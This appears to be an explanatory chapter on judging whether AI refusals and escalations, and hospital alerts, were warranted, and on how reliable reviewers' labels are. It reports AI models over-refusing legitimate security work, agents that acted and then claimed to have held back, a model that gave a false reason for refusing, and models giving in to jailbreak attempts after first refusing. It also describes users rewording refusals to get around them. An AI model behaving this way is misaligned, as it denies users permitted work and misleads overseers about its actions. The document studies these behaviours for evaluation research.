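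After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts (95% interval 7% to 23%). Staff were about twice as likely to order intravenous fluids within 12 hours of an alert. The drawbacks were more emergency resuscitation calls, more patients starting dialysis, and more cases of *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on. A log that recorded only whether staff responded to each alert would not have shown the lower risk of death or the additional infections.

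The medical newsletter Sensible Medicine criticises the journal that published SCREEN for stressing the relative reduction in deaths rather than the much less impressive absolute one. A 15% reduction means 15 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients if 10% would otherwise die, but 3 fewer if 2% would. The adjustment also matters a good deal. The software flagged 17.6% of patients while the alerts were hidden and 14.6% once staff could see them. Showing staff an alert can't prevent that alert, so something else about the patients or their care must have differed between the two periods. Wards had hidden alerts first and visible ones later, during a pandemic, which makes such differences likely.

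Studies without random assignment leave more room for doubt. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* reports on 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals that began sending alerts from another of Epic's models to their rapid response teams. According to the results published in July 2026, mortality fell from 23.1% before the change to 18.6% after it, a 24% reduction in the odds of death. The reduction was 18% after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, so some of the raw improvement came from having healthier patients. The rest could be due to the alerts, other improvements in care over the same period, or both.

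*P-WIN deployment* (2026) measures how well an alert in a children's intensive care unit predicted critical events, such as resuscitation or an unplanned breathing tube, but not whether it helped patients. Over three months, 62 of 1,005 patients had a total of 99 such events. The software flagged 73% of them between 1 and 24 hours ahead, compared with 39% for the unit's existing automated tool and 23% for the staff's regular assessments. The 99 include only events that nobody prevented, so if staff saw an alert and acted in time to spare a child the breathing tube, that alert counts as a false alarm.

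## Refusals and escalations, whose value depends on what a person does next

After a chatbot refuses a request, the person who made it may give up, reword it, try another chatbot or find the answer with a search engine. The outcome depends on what that person does, whereas the outcome of a car's braking depends mostly on speeds, distances and a few seconds of other people's driving. To judge the refusal, an evaluator needs to know what the person would have done with the answer and what they did without it, but the company's log usually contains neither.

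### One request from three people

Suppose three people each ask a chatbot for ten messages that would make another chatbot ignore its safety instructions. A safety researcher wants to test the customer-service bot her company will release on Monday. A student has read about such tricks and is curious. A would-be attacker wants a shop's chatbot to reveal other customers' addresses. The chatbot refuses all three, and the three log entries are identical.

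| Who asked, and what they do next | With an answer | After the refusal | Effect of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, who rewords the request | Tests the bot | Tests it ten minutes later | Small cost |
| Researcher, who gives up | Finds a weakness and fixes it | Releases the bot with the weakness | May cause harm |
| Student, who loses interest | Learns something | Reads something else | Small cost |
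| Attacker, who finds a list on a forum | Gets the addresses | Gets them a day later | Delay |
| Attacker, who gives up | Gets the addresses | Gets nothing | Harm prevented |

The refusal was a necessary intervention only in the last row. An operator can't tell which row an entry belongs to, but might still ask whether refusing this kind of request is a good policy. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people send it: 690 students, 300 researchers and 10 attackers. If the chatbot answers, 5 of the attackers succeed; if it refuses, 3 do. Each successful attack does 100 units of harm, so refusing prevents 200 units. But 200 researchers lose 0.1 units each by rewording, the other 100 give up and lose 1 unit each, and the students lose 0.05 units each. These losses total about 155 units, so refusing has a net benefit of about 45.

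Now suppose someone posts a better list of tricks on a forum, so that 4 attackers succeed despite the refusal. Refusing then saves only 100 units and loses 55 overall, although the company's log is unchanged. When an operator applies the threshold for stopping to a refusal, only the loss the refusal would prevent counts, and that can be much smaller than the harm the answer could contribute to.

### What people do after a refusal

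The person's next message is the easiest evidence to collect. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) estimated how refusals change that message without running an experiment. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, two users sent the open model Vicuna-13b an identical request for a violent speech by a gangster. The model refused one user, who left, and answered the other, who continued the conversation.

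Kireyev compared many such conversations from two public collections, covering 15 models, to estimate how a refusal affects whether the user sends another message. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other 6 showed no clear effect. These estimates adjust for the prompt's content and a score for how risky it was, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the reply. Before the adjustment, users refused by the model Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue. After it, the estimated effect of the refusal was only 3 points, which could be chance.

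Most users who continued after a refusal still wanted the same thing. An AI model classified 3,046 messages that followed a refusal. Of the non-empty ones, 58% repeated or reworded the request and another 20% tried to get around the refusal, for instance with role-play or threats. Only 6.5% of messages that followed an answer used such tactics. In the GPT-3.5 data, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model generate another reply, and when Kireyev checked some of these conversations, that reply frequently contained what the model had just refused to write. In those cases, an operator who recorded the first refusal as harm prevented would have been wrong.

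Later messages are weak evidence of intent, because a researcher with a deadline rewords her request just as an attacker does. Silence is just as hard to interpret, since the person may have lost interest or asked another chatbot. Kireyev measured whether people continued, which doesn't show whether the refusal was right.

The method also works worst for the strictest models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, many of them so predictably that few comparable prompts got an answer. The same lack of overlap makes any fixed rule hard to evaluate from logs. The size of the effect also depends on the users. A refusal by the same version of GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample of risky prompts. Both collections come from sites popular with enthusiasts and testers, and the conversations date from 2023 to 2025.

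### What a stated purpose is worth

The researcher might have explained that she was testing her own company's product. Anyone can type that, so its value as evidence depends on who tends to type it. Suppose that half of the 300 researchers say it truthfully, 8 of the 10 attackers say it falsely, and no students say it. Of the 158 people who give this explanation, 8 are attackers, or 5%, compared with 1% of everyone who asked. The explanation is therefore a sign of higher risk, even though 95% of the people who give it are honest.

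This may partly explain an odd result in a study of 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models from 2024 often refused these requests, although everyone who asked was a legitimate defender. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which the defender mentioned this, with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team", and 11.6% of the others. Among requests containing a word like "exploit" or "payload", they refused 50% of those that included a statement of authorisation and 28.7% of those that didn't.

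Students may have mentioned their role mainly when a request was sensitive, which would produce the same pattern. To check, Campbell and colleagues rephrased refused requests without mentioning the role, and the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be due to chance, and resending the requests in their original wording, as in a placebo replay, would show how much.

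Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. They note that authorisation in real security work is explicit, auditable and tied to a person's role. A company that has checked a customer's employer once has much better evidence than a sentence in a prompt provides, though an attacker may still steal the customer's account.

The reason a model gives for refusing can also mislead a monitor. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a chat in which the model declined to collect data from a website, saying this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies. The actual reason was that it had no internet access. An operator who sorted refusals by their stated reasons would have classified this one as misuse instead of a missing feature.

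### Appeals

Some companies let people appeal decisions. The public figures cover account bans, which are harsher than refusals and give people more reason to appeal. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about one in 850, which sounds like a very low error rate.

The number of bans overturned on appeal is closer to a minimum than a full count of wrongful bans. Only 3.6% of bans were appealed, and 3.3% of those appeals succeeded. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, there would have been about 47,000 wrongful bans. The true number could be lower, since people who have done nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. It could also be higher, because someone wrongly banned may open an account with a competitor instead, and an appeal reviewer can repeat the original mistake.

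The success rate of appeals depends on who appeals at least as much as on how good the decisions were. Suppose there are 1,000 refusals, of which 200 were wrong, and reviewers never err. If 5% of the wrongly refused people and 5% of the correctly refused people appeal, there are 50 appeals and 10 succeed, or 20%. If persistent troublemakers raise the appeal rate among the correctly refused to 20%, there are 170 appeals and the success rate drops to 6%. In both cases the operator reverses 10 wrong refusals and never hears about the other 190.

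Trends are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of that year, a ratio of 5.1%, so appeals became rarer relative to bans as bans increased. The company may have become more accurate. It may also have started catching more accounts that nobody would defend, such as those that spammers open in bulk. Bans then rose to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). If 1% of those bans were mistaken, 114,000 people or companies would have been wrongly banned.

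### How much an answer adds

Refusing a request achieves little if the person can easily find the answer with a search engine. Researchers can measure how much the model adds by randomly assigning people to attempt a task with either a search engine alone or a search engine and the model. If 40% of the first group and 46% of the second complete the task, the model raises the completion rate by 6 percentage points. Even a perfect refusal policy could then only lower the rate back to 40%, because people can reach that rate with the search engine alone.

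Unlike stated purposes and appeals, this evidence doesn't rely on the honesty of the person asking. But the participants are volunteers who spend a few hours on a safe substitute task, whereas an attacker may have months and may get stuck at a stage the substitute leaves out. Once a freely downloadable model can give the same answer, the comparison group also changes, and a figure from the previous year overstates what a refusal achieves. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals burden defenders more than attackers, who can use unrestricted tools. That is plausible, but they did not measure how well attackers manage with those tools.

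### How often refusals are wrong

Calculating a wrongful refusal rate from ordinary traffic requires knowing which requests were legitimate. Campbell and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a setting where every request was legitimate. The three models refused 12.2% of requests overall, counting vague answers that avoided useful detail as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. Refusals were most common for requests to strengthen a system's defences (43.8%) and to analyse malicious software (34.3%), while the models refused no requests to analyse logs.

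The models refused 12.2% of legitimate requests. A manager reading a log of refusals wants to know what share of them were wrong, which also depends on how many requests are malicious. For models that refuse every malicious request and 12.2% of legitimate ones, about 92% of refusals are wrong if 1% of requests are malicious, but only about 11% are wrong if half are.

Newer models have mostly been tested on prompts designed to look dangerous.

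*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) is the main source for Claude Opus 5. It includes results on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts of this type. A separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts before Opus 5 could answer, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Almost three quarters of the wrongful refusals came from the classifier, so retraining the model to be less cautious would not have removed them. These rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary users are wrongly refused, because they seldom write such prompts.

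In the same work, the measured refusal rate depended heavily on the counting method. On a larger set of prompts, a search for typical refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's rate at 32.8%, while AI judges that considered the whole reply put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. For Opus 5, the search gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%, because that model refuses in a conversational tone. Campbell and colleagues also searched for phrases, so their 12.2% could be too high or too low.

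### Benchmarks that fix the right answer in advance

Benchmark designers can avoid guessing about intent by defining which requests deserve a refusal. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks for agents in simulated workplaces, and the two tasks in each pair differ in one detail. In one pair, the agent has to write a briefing from a policy document that should be the approved 2024 version. It should act if the records agree on the year, and hold back if the file's own data gives 2024 but the official register gives 2025.

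An agent passes a pair only if it acts in one version and refuses or asks a question in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. If the task involves changing something, such as sending money, software also checks whether the agent did it, regardless of what the agent says in its reply.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, but with a different balance of errors. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and held back in 65.4% of those that didn't, compared with 76.5% and 79.0% for Opus. A company would prefer Gemini if it worries more about needless stops than about damage, and Opus if it worries more about damage. Each model ran each task only once, so differences of a few points mean little.

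In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it acted anyway and then reported that it had held back. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. A monitor that checked only the final message would have logged these runs as refusals.

AgentAbstain counts a refusal and a question as equally good, and the run ends there because no simulated user replies, so it can't show whether the question was worth asking. Half of its tasks call for restraint, a far higher share than most agents would meet in real use. If only 5% did, and every failure to act counted as a needless stop, which overstates the problem somewhat, Opus 4.7 would stop rightly in about 40 of 1,000 tasks and needlessly in about 223. That means 15% of its stops would be right, compared with 77% in the benchmark.

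*BLINDSPOT* adds a user who talks with the agent for about 15 turns on average. An AI model plays this user as either an employee with a legitimate task or an attacker who adapts to each refusal. Many attacks have a "safe twin" in which the same kind of request is allowed. For example, the agent should refuse to send a confidential finance report to an outside consultant without approval, but should share it with an authorised colleague.

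| Model | Carried out the prohibited action | Wrongly refused the safe twin | Gave in later, after first refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 16% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 15% | 27% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 32% | 60% |

The last column is a reason to wait until the conversation is over before scoring a refusal. GPT-4o eventually did what the attacker wanted in more than a quarter of the attacks it first refused. Some other figures in the paper need correcting. The paper reports that Llama-3.3-70B completed 98% of the safe twins and wrongly refused 9%, which adds up to 107% even though each run can have only one outcome.

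BLINDSPOT also proposes a way to compare interventions. It restores a run to the moment before a risky action and branches it into up to nine options, which include blocking the action, asking for clarification, restricting it to a permitted part, requesting approval and escalating to a person. The preferred option is the least disruptive one that prevents the harm. When a user wrongly says that management has approved sending the report to the consultant, blocking and requesting approval both keep the report safe, but only requesting approval leaves the task open. The paper gives no results from these branches, so it is still unknown how much better asking is than blocking. It does separate branches that the software ran from those whose outcome it only estimated, which any such results would need to do.

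The simulated users also differ from real ones in ways that make caution look better than it is. The legitimate employee is instructed to cooperate if the agent wants approval and to suggest whom to ask, so a needless question does almost no harm, whereas Kireyev found that real users sometimes leave. The simulated attacker never tries another chatbot, so every refusal that holds looks as if it prevented harm.

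### Asking a person as buying information

An escalation spends someone's time to find out whether an action is safe. Suppose that asking costs 1 unit and has a 10% chance of averting a loss of 30. It gains

$$0.10 \times 30 - 1 = 2$$

units on average. In nine cases out of ten the person replies "go ahead" and the question has changed nothing. As with the hundred stops at a 3% risk, that does not make those nine questions mistakes.

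Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, tested whether AI models make this kind of decision sensibly. The models had to choose between launching a system at once and first spending points on safety evidence. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling scored 0. If a problem always makes the launch fail, checking first lets the model cancel and score 0 instead of losing 150. Compared with launching at once, checking therefore gains $150p - k$ points on average, where $p$ is the chance of a problem and $k$ is the number of points spent on the check. A 30-point check loses 15 points on average when $p$ is 10% and gains 75 when it is 70%.

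The probability should therefore matter a lot, but raising it from 10% to 70% increased how often any of the four models checked by at most 21 percentage points. Severity had a much larger effect. OpenAI's o3 checked in 15% of cases when the possible problem was negligible and 89% when it was grave. The number of points required for a check also mattered. In a smaller set of cases, all four models always checked when no points were required, but when a check required 60 points, GPT-5.5 checked only 33% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 72%. Nearly all of the explanations for checking described weighing expected gains and losses, so a model's stated reason for asking, or for not asking, is poor evidence of what drove the decision. However, the models were spending points on documents, which can be obtained more reliably than a person's attention.

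#### Reviewers who approve by habit

The gain of 2 units assumes that the person reads the question, recognises the danger and replies in time. If $q$ is the probability that the person does all three when the action is harmful, the gain is $0.10 \times q \times 30 - 1$, which is positive only if $q$ is above one third.

| Reviewer | $q$ | Average gain per question |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every harmful action, in time | 100% | 2 |
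| Approves half of the harmful actions by habit | 50% | 0.5 |
| Would catch them all, but replies in time to only 30% | 30% | −0.1 |
| Approves four in five harmful actions by habit | 20% | −0.4 |

A reviewer's answers become habitual partly because of the other questions the agent asks. Suppose an agent asks ten questions a day, each with a 10% chance of concerning a harmful action, and the reviewer catches 90% of those. The day's gain is 17 units. The developers then add 90 questions about actions with a 5% risk. If the reviewer stayed as attentive, each would gain 0.35 units, so every addition looks worthwhile. But if a hundred questions a day make the reviewer skim and catch only 50% of the harmful actions, the day ends with a loss of 17.5 units. Testing each question in isolation would miss this loss, because each question also reduces the attention left for the next one.

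Users accept nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts, but the approval rate alone doesn't show whether they read carefully and few of the actions are bad, or whether they hardly read at all. An operator can find out by planting a few requests that should be rejected, with the action disabled in case the reviewer approves it. A reviewer who rejects 4 out of 20 planted requests has a $q$ of roughly 20%, and asking that reviewer for approval probably costs more money than it saves.

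#### Replies that come too late

If an agent asks a question at two in the morning and the user wakes at seven, the result depends on what the agent does in between. If it goes ahead after ten minutes without a reply, it has learned nothing from asking. If it cancels the task, it has turned the escalation into a refusal. If it waits, the delay may do more harm than asking the question does. When the delay causes a loss of 5 units instead of 1, even a perfect answer leaves an average loss of 2. Waiting can also be dangerous, for instance if the agent has stopped halfway through moving a database.

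An escalation is worthless if the person who answers knows no more than the agent, even if the reply is prompt and careful. The user who said no to deleting "customers_old" was guessing, because they didn't know what the table was for. A would-be attacker who is asked to confirm that the purpose is legitimate will say that it is. The question about the finance report should go to the manager who supposedly approved it, because the manager knows whether that is true and has less reason to lie than the person making the request.

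## Why reviewers disagree and what their labels are worth

Whatever method an operator uses, someone usually reads a record and labels it. Suppose two reviewers read the entry about "customers_old", and one labels the pause warranted and the other unwarranted.

Two reviewers may disagree about what happened, for instance because only one noticed that the agent could have looked up which programs read the table. They may disagree about what would have happened otherwise, if one assumes that the agent would have deleted the table and the other that it would have made a backup first. Or they may agree on both but weigh the downsides differently, if one thinks a minute of the user's time hardly matters and the other worries that frequent questions teach users to stop reading them.

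| Reviewers disagree about | More evidence | Clearer rules | More reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Often settles it | Help a little, by telling reviewers where to look | Catch each other's oversights |
| What would have happened otherwise | Helps if it comes from a replay, an experiment or a check of the system | Fix which alternative to compare with | Average out individual guesses, but not errors they share |
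| How to weigh the costs | Helps little once the costs are known | Settle the label, after someone has chosen the weights | Show how widely opinions differ |

Hospital reviewers agree more about what happened than about what could have happened instead. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a committee reviewed the records of patients who had died, and then reviewed them again. Its reliability was good on whether medical care had harmed the patient, but only fair on whether anyone could have prevented the harm. Clearer rules don't remove this difficulty. In a large English study, *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, the reviewers had training, a standard form and experts to consult, but their reliability was still only moderate. Even when a form specifies which alternative to consider, reviewers still have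 to judge what it would have led to.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who both call most events warranted will often agree by chance. Kappa measures how much they agree beyond chance. Suppose they label 100 events as follows.

| | Second reviewer: warranted | Second reviewer: unwarranted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: warranted | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| First reviewer: unwarranted | 7 | 5 | 12 |
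| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 events. If each had kept the same totals but assigned the labels at random, both would have said "warranted" for 0.88 × 0.87 of the events and "unwarranted" for 0.12 × 0.13, which adds up to 78.1%. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.781}{1 - 0.781} \approx 0.31.$$

This is close to the 0.28 that the reviewers in Seoul reached when they judged doctors' responses.

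Kappa depends heavily on how lopsided the categories are. If the reviewers had agreed on 43 warranted and 42 unwarranted events and split the other 15 as before, they would still agree 85% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance would be only 50%, and kappa would be 0.70.

Some statisticians treat this as a defect of kappa, and they are partly right. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* compared seven measures in rating sessions where the researchers could observe the real reliability, which averaged 0.56. Kappa's estimates averaged about 0.24, and simple percentage agreement was 0.13 too high. AC1, a measure that calculates chance agreement differently, was off by 0.09 on average. For the 100 events above, AC1 is 0.81.

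But the low kappa also reflects a real disagreement about which events were unwarranted. Of the 20 events that at least one reviewer called unwarranted, both reviewers agreed on only 5. A manager who wants a list of unwarranted stops to fix would get a very different list from each reviewer. Neither the 85% nor the 0.81 shows this, but the four counts in the table do. No measure of agreement shows whether the labels are correct, since two reviewers who always make the same mistakes agree perfectly.

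### Were the deaths preventable?

The best-known dispute over such labels concerns deaths in American hospitals. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients a year. The estimate relied on doctors who read patients' records and judged whether an error had caused each death.

In 2001 Rodney Hayward, of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and Timothy Hofer tested how much such figures depend on the reviewer. According to *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), 14 specialists in internal medicine completed 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven of the department's hospitals.

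| What the reviewers estimated | Share of deaths |
|---|---|
| At least possibly preventable with the best care | 22.7% |
| Probably or definitely preventable | 6% |
| Patient would have left hospital alive with the best care | 6% |
| Patient would have lived at least three months in good cognitive health, after adjustment for the reviewers' variability | 0.5% |

The last row both leaves out patients who would soon have died anyway and corrects for disagreement among reviewers. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, in almost every case where one reviewer blamed an error for the death, most of the others did not.

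This kind of disagreement tends to raise the estimated rate of preventable deaths. Most hospital deaths aren't preventable, so reviewers have many chances to wrongly call a death preventable and few chances to make the opposite mistake. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) used simulations based on earlier studies to measure the effect. They put the reliability of the average of three reviewers at about 0.45, meaning that 45% of the variation in those averages reflects real differences between cases. That implies a reliability of about 0.21 for a single reviewer. Counting a death as preventable when two of three reviewers said so overestimated the rate by 50% to 100%, compared with using 50 reviewers per death.

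Lucian Leape, who had helped write the Institute of Medicine's report, rejected the 0.5% in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (Leape, 2001). He pointed out that only 29 of the patients had more than two reviews, and that 6% of 111 deaths is about seven people. The 0.5% is about half a patient, so it is a sum of small probabilities and depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. Leape also noted that the 6% was close to the 8% in one of his earlier studies, and suspected that doctors who had read the alarming headlines wanted to find fewer fatal errors.

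These objections to the sample are strong, but they don't explain away the disagreement between reviewers. Leape's other main objection was about values. He considered it indefensible to treat an error as less important because the patient was going to die soon. Prognosis has to be considered when estimating how many years of life better care would save, but not when looking for errors to fix. More reviews of the same deaths couldn't settle whether the hospitals should have been counting years of life or errors.

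### Reviewers who know how it ended

In these studies every reviewer knew that the patient had died. Experiments show how much knowing the outcome can affect people's judgments, including those of professionals judging cases in their own field. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, sent four emergency cases to 191 Dutch doctors and told them at random that the patient did well, that the patient did badly, or nothing about the outcome. The care described was the same in each version.

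| Case, with the quality of care the researchers intended | Called adequate after a good outcome | With no outcome given | After a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Injury, below-average care | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain, poor care | 24% | 8% | 5% |

In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the outcome made no clear difference. The middle column shows how doctors judged the care when they didn't know the outcome. With good care, doctors who knew of a good outcome gave similar judgments, while a bad outcome halved approval. With poor care, mainly the good outcome changed the verdict. Reviewers who looked only at incidents would therefore judge sound decisions that ended badly too harshly, and reviewers who also looked at lucky escapes could excuse poor decisions.

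Knowing the bad outcome also produced hindsight bias. In the abdominal pain case, doctors who knew the patient had done badly put the chance of that outcome at 32%, compared with 15% among doctors who didn't know the outcome. An older experiment, *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991), gave anaesthetists 21 cases in two versions. They were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was severe and permanent.

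Asking reviewers for written reasons doesn't reveal whether the outcome biased their judgment. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 62 supervisors graded trainee doctors who had overlooked a possible diagnosis. The average grade was 6.26 out of 10 when the oversight did no harm and 5.25 when it harmed the patient, with a pass mark of 6. Yet 97% of the supervisors' comments were about the trainee's reasoning, which was identical in both versions. When the supervisors graded again after writing their comments, the scores hardly changed.

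Hiding the outcome from reviewers helps when they judge whether a stop was justified. A larger panel would not help, because knowing the outcome would bias all its members in the same way. Reviewers do need to know the outcome to judge whether the stop was necessary, so they should record their first verdict before seeing it.

### Correcting a rate for reviewer error

Labels that are often wrong can still give a good estimate of a rate, provided the operator knows how often they are wrong. Suppose reviewers call 40% of a company's stops unnecessary. They catch 80% of the truly unnecessary stops, which is their sensitivity, $s_e$. They correctly clear 70% of the rest, which is their specificity, $s_p$. If $\pi$ is the true share of unnecessary stops, the share $p$ that reviewers call unnecessary consists of the ones they catch and the ones they wrongly accuse:

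$$p = s_e\,\pi + (1 - s_p)(1 - \pi).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1} = \frac{0.4 + 0.7 - 1}{0.8 + 0.7 - 1} = \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 20\%.$$

As a check, suppose 200 of 1,000 stops were unnecessary. The reviewers catch 160 of these and wrongly label 240 of the other 800 as unnecessary, so they report 400 in total. The reported rate is 40%, twice the true rate of 20%, and 60% of the "unnecessary" labels are wrong. The correction doesn't identify which labels those are.

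Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. It divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If that denominator is zero, reviewers label necessary and unnecessary stops as unnecessary equally often, and their labels contain no information about the rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when the denominator is close to zero, small errors in sensitivity and specificity produce very large errors in the estimated rate.

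Even in the example, where the sum is 1.5, small errors in the specificity change the corrected rate a lot. If the 70% specificity was measured on 100 stops known to have been needed, its 95% interval runs from about 61% to 79%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from 2% to 32%, before allowing for any error in the sensitivity. Each percentage point of error in the specificity moves the corrected rate by about 1.6 points, compared with 0.4 for the sensitivity. The company should therefore test reviewers mostly on stops that really were needed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a method for dividing test cases between needed and unneeded stops.

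Finding cases with known answers is the harder problem. Researchers checking an AI reviewer usually treat human labels as correct, but a company checking its human reviewers needs something better than another human opinion. It can sometimes get this by replaying the blocked actions to see what happens. It then gives reviewers the original records without the results and counts how often they are right. The company can also use actions that it let through in a randomised withholding experiment.

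The cases a company can replay are probably easier to judge, since they don't involve outside customers, banks or long delays. Error rates measured on them may therefore be too low for the other cases, but the formula assumes that the rates are the same for both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on the same kind of assumption. It tested how well GPT-5.4 could tell whether two items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs, the model's sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 97%, and these figures were used to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

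### Majority votes, discussion and models of reviewer skill

A majority vote is the simplest way to combine reviewers' labels. If three reviewers with the error rates above judge each stop independently, the majority calls 35% of stops unnecessary, which is better than a single reviewer's 40% but still far above the true 20%. With 51 reviewers, the figure would be almost exactly 20%.

Majority voting works this well only when each reviewer is right more often than wrong about both kinds of case. Reviewers of hospital deaths can fall well short of that standard. Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, had four randomly chosen doctors rate each of 480 deaths in Ottawa from 0 (not preventable) to 100. This avoided the uneven numbers of reviews that Leape had criticised. The reliability of a single doctor's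 rating was only 0.14, and 80% of ratings were 0.

A statistical model sorted the deaths into two groups by their patterns of ratings. The researchers called one group, which held 8.4% of the deaths, "possibly preventable". A doctor rated a death in this group above 50 only 25% of the time. At that rate, counting a death when at least two of three doctors rated it above 50 would catch 16% of the group, fewer than one doctor alone would catch. Counting a death when any of the three rated it above 50 would catch 58%.

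The model estimates the doctors' error rates without a trusted standard. With three reviewers and two labels, there are eight possible patterns of votes. Their shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each reviewer, and the true rate of positive cases. With two reviewers, there are only three numbers for five unknowns, so the method needs further assumptions.

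The model also assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If they all overestimate how preventable a death was because they know the patient died, the model treats their shared error as the truth. Kobewka and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also decline to say how many of the 8.4% better care would have saved, because the model identified deaths that doctors tend to rate as more preventable, and the ratings don't prove that those patients could have lived. The interval for the 25% is also wide, from 0% to 32%.

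These models can also estimate the probability that a single label is correct. Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania (2007), in *Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty*, used Bayesian statistics to combine doctors' ratings of harm from medical care. For the company whose true rate is 20%, a stop that one reviewer calls unnecessary has a 40% chance of being unnecessary. The chance rises to 64% if a second independent reviewer agrees, and to 83% if a third does too.

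Reviewers who discuss a case no longer judge it independently. They usually end up closer to agreement, but another group discussing the same case might reach the opposite verdict. Kobewka and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Hofer and colleagues, which found that discussion did not improve the reliability of reviews of hospital care. Discussion is still useful for disputes about what happened, because one reviewer can show another the relevant line in the record. It is best for reviewers to record their own labels before any discussion, so that the original disagreement remains visible.

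### When the disagreement is about values

Averaging labels or putting them to a vote treats disagreement as error. Recent studies question this in AI safety, where companies use labels to train models as well as to judge them. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of disagreement in 350 chatbot conversations, each of which 123 people had labelled as safe or unsafe. They fitted simple rules to each person's labels and compared these with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

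Some people misread the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others found a gap in the policy, which did not specify whether a chatbot that changes the subject has responded adequately or should have refused outright. The researchers recommend better instructions for misreadings, a clearer policy for gaps, and deliberation for differences in values. They warn that a majority vote hides all three problems.

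Their evidence on values is weaker. In one conversation, the user insisted that the Earth was flat and the chatbot replied kindly before moving on to Mount Everest. Millennials mostly called this unsafe, while older people were more likely to accept it. With only 350 conversations and many possible rules, some differences between groups will be due to chance. Oesterling and colleagues also suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's, so that a reply counts as unsafe if any group finds it unsafe. Their rules can only add "unsafe" labels, so a company that trained its guardrails this way would get more refusals, including needless ones. The people affected by those needless refusals would have no rule of their own.

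Experts disagree as well. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists practise together for 90 minutes and then rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health on eight five-point scales. Reliability for a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least about replies on ADHD, though the gap was only about 0.14 points.

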